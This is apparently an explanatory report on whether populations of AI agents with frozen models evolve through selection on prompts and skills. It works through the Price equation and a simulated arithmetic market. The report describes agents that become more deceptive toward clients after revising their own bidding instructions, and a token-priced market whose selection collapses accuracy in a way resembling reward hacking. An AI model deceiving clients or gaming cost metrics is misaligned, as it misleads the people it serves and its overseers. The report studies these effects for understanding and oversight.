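# Can networks of AI agents evolve when their underlying models stay fixed?

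## What stays fixed and what can change in a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks step by step. The model produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running code or messaging another agent, then feeds the results back to the model. The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. In many deployments nobody changes the weights between tasks, and engineers then call the model frozen. The rest of the agent, called the harness, consists of instructions, tools, memory and control code. It is ordinary text and software, which people and programs can copy, edit and delete.

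Agents can also work in networks, where they exchange messages, reusable instructions or finished work. The question is whether such a network can evolve, in roughly the biological sense, while every model in it stays frozen. The answer depends on which parts of an agent can change and on what "evolve" means, since researchers in this field use the word for several different processes.

### The parts of one agent

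A small firm might use a coding assistant to maintain its web shop. The model's weights are on the servers of the company that trained it, and the firm can send text to the model but cannot change it. The firm's own machines store a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each task), a short memory file where the assistant keeps notes about the project, and three skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, that an agent can load for a kind of task. The assistant's skills are for changing the database layout, running the tests and writing release notes. Control code passes text to the model and carries out the commands that come back.

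During a session, the model also works from a text called the context, which holds the request, any skill the assistant has loaded and the output of every command so far. The context disappears when the session ends. Suppose the assistant spends an hour tracing failing tests to one missing setting. The weights haven't changed, so they don't store the discovery. If the assistant added a line about it to its memory file or to the test skill, tomorrow's session starts with that lesson, but otherwise the assistant may well spend another hour finding the same cause.

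Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this division a compact notation. They write the behaviour of a deployed system, its policy, as a pair:

π = (π_θ, π_S)

Here π_θ is the model with its weights θ, and π_S is the persistent artifact state, which covers the tools, skills, workflows, stored knowledge and tests that remain from one task to the next and shape what the system does. After each task t, an update rule F produces the next version of the pair from the current version and the record of everything observed so far:

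(π_θ,t+1 , π_S,t+1) ← F(π_θ,t , π_S,t , Obs_1:t)

F may alter either component. In the special case of a frozen model, π_θ stays fixed and F changes only π_S.

Lin and colleagues' own system, A-Evolve, works within that special case. The agent can read the artifacts while solving a task but cannot write to them. Later a separate process, the evolver, reviews the records of a batch of tasks, diagnoses recurring failures and proposes edits, which take effect only if they pass checks. The resulting artifacts are plain files: Python modules for tools, written procedures for skills and a JSON knowledge base for facts. In one case the agent repeatedly got an authorisation error because it logged in to an app but left the access token out of its next request. The evolver wrote a small tool that stores the token and supplies it automatically.

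On 50 test tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 32% without persistent updates and 64% with the accumulated files. Haiku's weights were identical in both conditions. However, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the files, so some of the gain probably came from Sonnet's competence, which Haiku could draw on by reading them.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the fixed and changeable parts slightly differently. It defines an agent as A = (M, H), where M is a frozen model and H is a harness that can include the agent's own source code. The paper applies the same four improvement methods to two coding agents, MiniSWE and Codex. The methods could rewrite MiniSWE's inner source code, but in Codex they could change only an outer layer of prompts, skills, configuration and external orchestration.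 How much of an agent can change therefore depends partly on which files the methods are allowed to edit, and the same model can be part of a very malleable agent or a fairly rigid one.

### Architecture and weights

People often ask this question about agents with a fixed "architecture", usually meaning that both the model's design and its learned weights stay the same. Strictly, the architecture is only the design, which covers how many layers of calculation the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The weights are the values that training fills in. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently, because one may still have random weights and produce noise while the other has learned to write code. Ordinary training changes a model's behaviour without changing its architecture, so the question is harder when the weights are fixed too.

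An agent's prompts and its model's weights can change separately, even though some methods change both. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for RL* (2026) describes a method in which the model tries several system prompts from a population on each problem. The method uses the resulting rewards to update each prompt's rating, as part of a cycle that selects, recombines and mutates prompts. It also uses them to adjust the weights by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded responses more likely. The architecture stays the same. Without the weight updates, the population of prompts would still change around a frozen model, though the frozen weights would limit what any prompt could get the model to do.

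### What selection requires

The best-known statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness).

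While these hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will undergo evolutionary change.

Suppose the firm's database skill came from a registry, a shared store where people and agents publish and fetch skills. Someone uploads a second version with one extra instruction, to back up the database before doing anything else, which introduces variation. Over a month, agents fetch the backup version 400 times and the older one 90 times, and some users republish what they fetched with small edits, so the two versions differ in fitness. Nearly all the descendants of the backup version keep the backup instruction, which is heredity. The share of agents that back up first will therefore rise, even though no model has learned anything.

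System prompts also meet the conditions for evolution. Teams often start a new agent by copying an old one's prompt. They copy some prompts more than others, and they keep most of the wording.

Fitness here means the expected number of copies a version leaves, whatever the reason. The backup version may spread because it prevents disasters or because its listing has a better title.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrects Lewontin's third principle by requiring only the trait to be heritable, not fitness. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, average height rises in the next, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. A skill that spreads during a month of database failures and has no advantage afterwards would be the same kind of case.

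Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring resemble their parents, and the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* takes it to mean that if the conditions hold for a trait, we should expect that trait to evolve. The Price equation expresses the same dependence in algebra. On that reading, we need to check whether a given collection of skills meets the conditions, but we don't need to settle whether agents are alive or much like organisms.

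Lewontin's conditions also don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural transmission as well as genes. Resources don't have to be scarce. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. The conditions don't require intention or any change in an individual during its life.

The copying need not be exact either. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. A model that paraphrases a prompt while passing it on can therefore still transmit the traits that matter.

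One of Lewontin's examples is close to the frozen-model case. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules into a test tube with chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Occasional copying errors produced variants, and some multiplied faster and took over the mixture. When a substance that hinders copying was present, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The experimenters supplied the enzyme, and only the RNA evolved. A frozen model that reads, rewrites and passes on skills has a role similar to the enzyme's.

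The analogy is weakest at the source of variation. The enzyme makes blind mistakes, whereas a model edits a skill for a purpose given in its instructions. Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can still act on variation that is biased, even toward adaptation, but may then explain less of the result. This caveat matters for agents. If a model writes an excellent skill at the first attempt and everyone adopts it, selection explains why the skill spread but very little of its quality.

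If the firm's administrator deletes unused skills, the mix of skills changes but nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat such deletion as a part of natural selection that is insufficient by itself. Copying speed clearly does matter for selection. In his example, every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. A then multiplies by 2 per day and B by √2, about 1.41, so A's share grows. Skills don't have distinct generations, so a comparison of their fitness must specify a period of time.

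### Three processes called evolution

People say that models are evolving when a developer trains a better model to replace an old one. Lin and colleagues call this "offline parametric evolution" in their taxonomy, meaning that training changes the weights before deployment. That process is outside the scope of this report, which is about models whose weights stay fixed.

Much of the recent literature uses "evolution" to mean the revision of one agent by itself or by a helper process. *Synergy* (2026), a design for a general-purpose agent, uses "Lifelong Evolution" for the process that turns an agent instance from an interchangeable copy of a base model into a distinct individual suited to its deployment. The coding assistant that writes down the missing test setting is a small example. A biologist would more likely call this learning, since it can happen to a single agent without a population.

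In the third sense, a population changes because some variants leave more copies than others. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies this sense to harnesses around a frozen model and insists that it means "natural selection" literally. Its program keeps an archive of harness versions. Each round, it picks a parent, makes a small edit and tests the child on real tasks. It adds the child to the archive only if the total gain is positive and the losses on tasks the parent could solve stay within a set tolerance. On WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the share of real tasks the agent solved on a single attempt rose from 43.5% to 93.0%.

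Zhang and colleagues use "fitness" to mean the measured rate of solved tasks, which is different from the number of copies. The two tend to rise together in DarwinX because the program chooses parents largely by their accumulated gains on tasks. In an open registry they may not, and a mediocre skill can be the most copied.

Whether "natural" belongs in the DarwinX paper's title depends on what the word is meant to convey. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. DarwinX is a breeder scenario, since its developers chose the benchmarks and wrote the admission rules. Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, so DarwinX can still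 be a real case of selection. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who has to oversee such systems, because people who control reproduction can stop it.

Researchers disagree about how close present systems are to a dangerous ecosystem. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote their critic's view that their assessment of the distance is "overstated". They begin their answer with the precautionary principle, which is more about when to act than how near the danger is. Whether the danger is near or far, a risk assessment should examine the agentic system around the model as well as the model's own capabilities, as Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

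The question about networks concerns evolution in the population sense. In practice, this is hard to separate from self-revision, partly because the methods are so similar. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) sorts methods for improving frozen agents into those that refine a single skill in sequence, those that evolve sets of prompts or agents, and those that build up memories or playbooks. It finds that they all repeat the same loop of proposing a change, scoring the resulting agent, and keeping the higher scorer. The two processes can also overlap, since an agent that improves its own skill and then publishes it adds a new variant to the population.

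If every agent's files were read-only from the moment it was created, agents could not revise themselves, but the population could still change, provided that agents differed and people or programs copied some of them more than others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reserve "Darwinian" for this case, in which each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed and the population adapts only as better-suited individuals become more common. They use "Lamarckian" when individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, and "agent-directed" when individuals go further and generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Most agents that can edit their own files and share them would be Lamarckian or agent-directed.

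## How a population adapts while none of its members learns

When no agent can revise its own instructions, the average behaviour of a population can still shift if some prompts leave more copies than others, or if the copies differ from their originals in a consistent direction. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, adds up these two effects. It applies to anything with parents and descendants, including prompts.

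### The Price equation

Suppose we record every system prompt in use this week and every prompt in use next week, and we know which of this week's prompts each new one came from. We also measure one trait of each prompt as a number, for instance the share of arithmetic problems that an agent with that prompt solves. The equation is then:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a prompt's trait value and w is the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average, so w̄ is the average number of copies and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from this week to next.

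Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when prompts with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait and the number of copies are unrelated.

E(wΔz)/w̄ is the transmission term. Δz is the difference between a prompt and the average of its copies, and E is the average over all of this week's prompts. Multiplying by w gives more weight to prompts with many copies, because a prompt that nobody copies cannot pass on any change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines selection as the covariance and counts all other change as transmission. For prompts, that would include both careless paraphrase and deliberate improvement.

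Suppose half the prompts in a population tell the model to write out its steps, and half do not. Agents with step-writing prompts solve 90% of their problems, and each of these prompts leaves 1.4 copies on average. The other agents solve 10%, and their prompts leave 0.6 copies. Average accuracy is then 0.50 and the average number of copies is 1, so:

selection = (1.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1)/2 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16

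With perfect copying, average accuracy would rise to 0.66. But suppose rewriting blurs the instruction a little, so that each copy of a step-writing prompt scores 0.05 below its parent, while copies of the other prompts stay the same:

transmission = (1.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × 0)/2 = −0.035

Average accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.625. Of the new prompts, 70% descend from step-writers and score 0.85, while the other 30% score 0.10, so the average is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.625.

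Dividing by w̄ keeps overall growth from affecting the result. If every prompt left twice as many copies, the covariance would double to 0.32, but w̄ would also double, so selection would still add 0.16.

Gardner also writes the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating copies to the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.16 and the slope is 1. When all prompts are alike, the variance is zero, so selection has no effect, however strongly accuracy would affect copying.

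Even under steady selection, a population can get worse if nothing repairs or replaces what is lost in copying. If the example continues with the same copy numbers and the same loss per copy, average accuracy rises to 0.69 and then 0.70 over the next two weeks, then drops to 0.68. By then about 97% of prompts ask for steps, so selection has little variation left to act on, while the copying loss affects almost the whole population.

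The figures for those later weeks came from an added assumption that the copy numbers would stay the same, not from the equation. Critics have called the equation a tautology for this reason. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that it is a mathematical identity, true of any two populations linked by descent. He compares it to the analysis of variance, which also only rewrites a total as a sum of parts and is useful because the parts are informative. Price intended the equation for clarifying selection "rather than for numerical calculation".

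The identity is useful for studying agents because it shows what to record. If a registry logs only how many agents use each skill, its operators can detect a change in the mix. To find out how much of that change came from selection, they would also need to know which version each new version came from and how its behaviour differs from its parent's.

The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* warns that pure chance can inflate the covariance between a trait and the number of copies. Two prompts might be equally good at everything that affects copying, yet one leaves three copies and the other leaves one because of a random draw. If they also differ in politeness, the covariance between politeness and copies is not zero. Gardner addresses this by defining w as the expected number of copies, averaged over all possible outcomes. The selection term then contains only systematic differences,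 and the rest of the observed covariance is drift.

### Telling selection from biased copying

Biologists who see a trait move steadily in one direction usually suspect selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that this is usually reasonable for genes because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to function, so the transmission term (the average change introduced by copying) tends to be near zero. The inference fails for songs or stories that people learn from each other, because learners change them in consistent ways, which can produce a steady trend without selection.

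Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations and measured how unpredictable their songs were. Each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average. In another, learners chose teachers at random but forgot surprising details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, learners preferred singers with complicated songs, so selection favoured complexity, but forgetting outweighed it. Songs became simpler in all three simulations, and the three trend lines look almost identical.

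A language model that rewrites a prompt is more like Nettle's forgetful singers than an enzyme copying DNA. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), each model instance transformed a text and passed the result to the next, for 50 steps. The chains started from 20 human-written texts, and the models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now old. Each text had exactly one successor, so selection could not occur.

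Even so, the texts drifted towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, which Perez and colleagues call attractors. To measure an attractor's pull, they fitted a straight line predicting a text's final value from its starting value. A flat line means the chains ended at about the same value wherever they started. The pull was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, such as to continue the text or take inspiration from it, than when they were to rephrase it without changing its meaning. It was also stronger for toxicity than for length.

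If the prompts in a population become longer and more careful over many rounds of rewriting, the cause may be the rewriting model's tendency to write such prompts rather than selection. To test for selection, an experiment needs a comparison population in which the same model rewrites prompts in the same way, but a prompt's success doesn't affect how often it is copied.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

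*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. Its 20 agents all used the frozen model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same new problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer through a tool.

The agents had no memory and received no feedback. Nobody told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. Pilgrim and colleagues also switched off the model's extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before replying, so any reasoning it wrote out had to appear in its ordinary output.

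The same model created the founders by rewriting a plain starting prompt for an arithmetic service. It was told to rewrite the prompt "with variation" and could change its structure, constraints, sentences or framing. It had no information about the market, so it could not tailor its changes to what earned money.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer. The experimenters used two payment rules:

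- In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. A correct answer therefore earned 100 and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even.
- In the token condition, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which models produce text. An agent made a profit if it used fewer than 100.

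The average founder would go bankrupt in about five rounds under either rule. It lost about 215 units a round at 37% accuracy in the accuracy condition, and about 209 at 309 tokens in the token condition.

The program removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace that agent, it chose a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had the model rewrite the parent's prompt, and gave the new agent 1,000 units.

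We can describe a round of this market with the Price equation. An agent that survives counts as one descendant of itself, with its prompt unchanged. A bankrupt agent leaves no descendants, and a survivor whose prompt is rewritten to create one new agent leaves two. The population always returns to 20, so the mean number of descendants, w̄, is 1. The selection term is the covariance between an agent's number of descendants and its accuracy, and the transmission term measures how rewriting the prompts changed the new agents' accuracy.

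Pilgrim and colleagues ran each payment rule ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no money at all. There the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents. Averaged over the ten runs, the results were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Adjusted p | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Adjusted p |
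|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 0.016 | 312 to 443 | 0.016 |
| Token: charge per token | 37% to 10% | 0.020 | 309 to 160 | 0.016 |
| Neutral: random replacement | 38% to 67% | 0.117 | 310 to 383 | 0.129 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for values below 0.05. The adjustment makes each test stricter because the paper reports twelve of them, and some could look significant by luck. The tests count each run as one data point because agents within a run share ancestors, and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

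The two markets began with almost the same agents but ended up very different. No run in the token condition finished with higher accuracy or higher token use than any run in the accuracy condition. No individual agent improved or deteriorated, because its prompt and underlying model stayed the same while it was in the market.

By the final rounds of the accuracy condition, the evolved prompts contained phrases such as "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token condition, they contained "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The rewriting model had produced both kinds of wording without information about which would earn more, and the payment rules determined which kind was passed on to descendants.

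Pilgrim and colleagues also traced every final agent back to one of the 20 founders. In the token condition, an average of 1.3 founders had surviving descendants. Every surviving agent came from a single founder in eight of its ten runs, and the largest family made up 93% of the population on average. In the accuracy condition, an average of 5.1 founders had surviving descendants, and the largest family made up 47% of the population.

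In the neutral condition, an average of 6.7 founding families remained, and the largest made up 32% of the population. About two thirds of the founders had no surviving descendants, through chance alone. Losing most families is therefore weak evidence of selection in a population of 20, although none of the neutral runs ended with a single family.

Turnover helps explain the difference between the markets. In the accuracy condition, an average agent earned about 70 units a round at 94% accuracy, so bankruptcies became uncommon, and replacements averaged 0.74 a round. In the token condition, an average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, and replacements averaged 1.99 a round, which gave profitable families many more chances to spread.

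### The neutral condition

Selection may not account for all 57 percentage points of improvement in the accuracy condition, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, where the program picked parents at random. The 29-point rise is not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.039 before, 0.117 after). With only ten runs, however, a real effect of moderate size could easily miss the threshold. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias in the rewriting.

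Such a bias would be unsurprising. Token counts and accuracy both rose in the neutral runs, as they would if the model tended to make prompts more elaborate. The rewriting instruction was also open-ended, and Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction under open-ended instructions.

The fairer test of selection compares each market's final round with the neutral condition's final round. Accuracy was higher in the accuracy condition than in the neutral one (94% against 67%, adjusted p = 0.041). In the token condition, accuracy (p = 0.005) and token use (p = 0.002) were both lower than in the neutral one. Token use was higher in the accuracy condition than in the neutral one (443 against 383), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.212). There is therefore good support for selection as a cause of three of the four market changes, but the evidence is too weak to attribute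 the rise in token use to selection in the accuracy condition, where errors brought fines.

The neutral condition probably overstates how much biased rewriting contributed in the accuracy condition, because it involved more rewriting. It replaced two of the population's 20 members each round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the accuracy condition. If bias caused the whole neutral rise, each rewrite must have improved a prompt's accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. The same bias would raise the population's accuracy by only about 11 points over the accuracy runs. This estimate is rough, because rewriting may improve poor prompts more than good ones, but it suggests that selection produced most of the 57 points.

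The token condition is easier to interpret. Its turnover was close to the neutral condition's, and accuracy fell to 10% even though the suspected bias went the other way, towards longer working and better answers. Selection and transmission probably pushed in opposite directions, as in Nettle's simulation with the virtuosos, but here selection was stronger.

Some related work lacks neutral controls. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that biased rewriting might explain the changes in their donor-game experiment. The agents in that experiment also know the rules and devise strategies.

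### Why a charge for tokens lowered accuracy

In the token condition, an agent that wrote 80 tokens made the same profit whether its answer was correct or not. Accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use, which affected profit.

Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, average accuracy and average token use were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). The correlation was 0.82 within the accuracy condition, 0.81 within the token condition and 0.78 within the neutral condition. Copying was random in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the correlation. It arose because, in this setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplies five-digit numbers much more reliably when it writes out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens.

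The Price equation gives the general result in one line. Suppose the number of copies a prompt leaves depends only on its token use t, and falls by b for each extra token, so that w = a − bt. If z is accuracy, then:

Cov(w, z) = −b × Cov(t, z)

The rule for w does not include accuracy. But agents that write more tend to be right more often, so Cov(t, z) is positive and the selection term for accuracy is negative. If Cov(t, z) were zero, penalizing tokens would not change average accuracy.

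If we swap the copy numbers in the earlier example, the cheaper prompts without steps leave 1.4 copies each and the step-writing prompts leave 0.6. The selection term becomes −0.16, and with exact copying, average accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.34 in one generation. Average cost also falls, so someone who looked only at costs would see an improvement.

The same algebra applies when training changes a model's weights. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat a model's possible answers as the population and the change in each answer's probability as its fitness. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, following them correlated with being correct. In a separate evaluation, the trained models followed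 almost every wrong hint, although the reward never depended on agreeing with the user.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In their case, training changes the weights, so the resulting model behaves differently under every prompt. In the market experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the final population would return to its starting behaviour if given the starting prompt.

Pilgrim and colleagues note that the collapse in accuracy looks like reward hacking, in which an AI system obtains a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. In the usual account, the system optimises for a stated reward. Here no agent knew about a reward, so none could have exploited it. Questioning an agent about its intentions would have revealed, at most, that it was a calculator with instructions to be quiet. Finding the cause would have required examining the payment rule and the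 record of which agents descended from which.

This matters for anyone who hopes to control a population of agents by setting prices. Most deployed systems pay for tokens, so some pressure towards short answers is common. Where somebody checks the answers, inaccurate agents should lose work, so the market also rewards accuracy. The token condition paid for any submission, so it represents work that nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which the market prices both length and accuracy. This would be a useful test of whether a modest penalty for errors can offset the charge for length.

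The correlation also depends on which tools the agents have. In this experiment, their only tool was for submitting answers. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct, so a token charge would be much less likely to reduce accuracy. Changing the harness can therefore weaken the correlation between traits, but designers need to know about the correlation before they can address it. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers had already established the link between written steps and correct answers, but other correlations may be much harder to anticipate.

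### Limits of the market experiment

The experiment shows that a simple set of conditions is enough for selection to change how a population of agents behaves while the model stays frozen. It provides little evidence of how often those conditions occur elsewhere.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task. Pilgrim and colleagues chose five-digit numbers because accuracy in a pilot was close to 50%, so it could rise or fall. They also used the pilot to calibrate the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. If the model had always or never solved the task, accuracy would not have varied and selection could not have acted on it. The two payment rules differ both in whether errors are fined and in whether tokens cost money, so comparing them does not isolate a single cause.

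Agents in the "market" did not trade, set prices, communicate or compete for the same customer, so the word may also suggest more than the design contains. One agent's success affected another only through the replacement rule, which determined whose prompt the program copied. The design deliberately ruled out collusion and strategy, so the experiment did not test behaviour that depends on what other agents do.

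The replacement rule is the most serious limit on applying the result to open networks, because the experimenters decided when an agent should disappear, how to rank the survivors and how many could be parents. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their work with methods that search for better prompts under a specified measure of fitness, but they concede that it is "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". The experiment is therefore a breeder scenario, although the experimenters did not tell the agents what they were selecting for.

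The rule is crude, but companies do something similar. They try several prompts or harnesses, drop the ones that lose money and copy the ones that do well. A company that did this while looking only at its bills could produce the token condition by accident. Whether it would let accuracy fall to 10% before anyone noticed depends on how visible the errors are.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

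Competition can also change agents' prompts without population selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts and then revised their own instructions. The paper describes the outcome as the evolution of deception, but the process is closer to learning.

Each of its 50 scenarios gives two bidders a client's public request and gives each bidder a private profile of what it can offer. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior developer could finish in 10 days but would charge $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet the client's terms. The client, played by the model GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and never checks whether they deliver. A separate GPT-4o auditor compares each statement with the private profile and counts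 the falsehoods.

After a bidding session, the agent received the result and the client's feedback. It considered why it had won or lost, proposed a better strategy and rewrote its instructions to match. Ying and colleagues allowed one revision and tested six models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max-Preview.

When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 before the revision to 0.48 after it, and the share of its conversational turns that contained a falsehood rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Under instructions that allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56 and its share of deceptive turns from 0.70 to 0.82. Both measures also rose for the other models.

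The agents were already deceptive before revision, and revision made their deception denser and apparently more persuasive. Even without permission to deceive, every model told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its sessions before any revision. Afterwards, the figures were 90% to 98%.

The size of the improvement in win rates is also hard to interpret. Before revision, no model won more than 12% of its single-turn contests as either bidder, which seems inconsistent with instructions telling the client to pick one of the two. The auditor's judgements are better supported, since they agreed closely with those of human experts on 50 sampled sessions.

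Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision toward deception or honesty. On a subset of ten scenarios, agents advised to compete honestly could still win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest. But when they moved the revised agents into nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of them after deception-guided revision and 67% after honesty-guided revision. If clients cannot check promises or remember who broke them, it seems plausible that an exaggerated promise works with almost any client, whereas an honest pitch has to fit the particular job, but reputation could change the result considerably.

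The paper describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing whether deception qualifies would require a population of deceivers, some honest newcomers and a record of which group left more copies. One revision by one bidder cannot show this.

We can use the Price equation to state exactly how this differs from the market experiment. If we treat each revised agent as the only descendant of its earlier self, the number of descendants does not vary. Its covariance with deception is therefore zero, and the entire change is in the transmission term. In the token condition of the market experiment, transmission probably raised accuracy and selection lowered it.

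The two processes call for different safeguards. Ying's agents reasoned about their losses and what to do next, and their reflections often contained an explicit decision to deceive. Someone could read those reflections or restrict what the agents may write into their own instructions. The agents in the market experiment did no such reasoning, and locking the prompts of living agents would have had no effect because those prompts never changed. An intervention would have had to change the payment rule, how prompts were rewritten for new agents, or how parents were chosen.

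Many practical systems will combine selection with informed revision. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a population of prompted agents that gain wealth when they contribute to successful work. The system periodically makes slightly altered copies of wealthy agents, much as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. It removes agents whose wealth becomes negative, but a prompt generator can then revise a failed agent's prompt to correct what went wrong. Such a population improves partly because the system copies successful agents more often, and partly because a model revises prompts in response to failures. We can't tell from a rising success rate alone how much each contributes.

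## How new versions of prompts and skills are made, tested and kept

When developers breed prompts, skills or harnesses on purpose, their programs usually repeat one short cycle. Suppose the firm with the web shop wants a better version of its assistant's database skill. One round might go as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the versions it has stored, usually a high scorer but now and then a weaker one.
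2. It sends a language model the parent's text, the records of some failed attempts and an instruction to write an improved version.
3. It gives the new version to an agent and runs the agent on test tasks, such as adding a column to a table without losing any orders.
4. It compares the new version's score with the parent's and decides whether the new version may become a parent itself.
5. It files the text, the scores and the ancestry in an archive.

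A frozen model can do both the rewriting in step 2 and the work in step 3. Steps 1 and 4 determine how many descendants a version leaves, so any selection happens there.

Researchers were running cycles like this by 2023, when Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt kept populations of prompts and used a language model to alter and combine them. Promptbreeder also evolved the instructions that told the model how to alter a prompt. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that such prompt optimisers changed only instruction text and left tools and control code fixed. Later systems applied the cycle to skills, workflows and eventually the agent's own source code.

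A comparison in *The Resolution Hypothesis* shows that methods differ most in how they decide what to keep. SkillOpt-Lite makes one edit to a skill per round and normally counts it as an improvement if the score on a separate set of validation tasks rises by at least two points. GEPA has the model rewrite a whole prompt and tries the result on three tasks before running a fuller test. In this comparison, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank kept everything the model wrote on three of the four benchmarks, so any improvement there had to come from the writing rather than from selection.

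### Rewriting compared with random mutation

A language model's rewrite, unlike a random mutation, can draw on evidence about what went wrong. DarwinX, Zhang and colleagues' program for evolving harnesses, chooses this evidence based on the agent's record on a task. If the agent has never solved the task, the rewriting model can study a successful run by a stronger solver. If the agent sometimes succeeds, the model can compare the agent's successful runs with its failed ones. Otherwise, the model works from a summary of failed runs.

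A version that leaves no copies can also influence later ones. After testing each version, DarwinX records in a shared memory what worked, what got worse and which failures were common, and the rewriting model reads this memory before making its next edit. An organism that dies without offspring has no comparable way to pass information about the mutation that killed it to its relatives' descendants.

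Parts can come from unrelated lineages too. A harness is a collection of files, so a developer or an agent can copy a testing script from one harness into another even if the two have no common ancestor. Bacteria similarly exchange genes across distant lineages, whereas animals mostly recombine genes within a species. DarwinX combines only branches that share an ancestor. It applies the edits they have made since that ancestor together, and keeps the merged version only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved.

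These advantages make useful variation more common, but not reliable. In one pool of 100 model-written skills that *The Resolution Hypothesis* examined, about 30% made the agent perform worse than it did without them.

### How much copying error a variant can survive

Rewriting can also destroy a good instruction by accident. The chemist Manfred Eigen studied the same problem in self-copying molecules in the 1970s and derived a limit called the error threshold.

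Let σ be a variant's copying advantage, meaning the number of copies it leaves for each copy that a competitor leaves. Let Q be the probability that a copy preserves whatever gives the variant this advantage. Copies that lose it join the competitors. If the variant makes up a share x of the population, its share in the next generation is:

x′ = σQx / (1 + (σ − 1)x)

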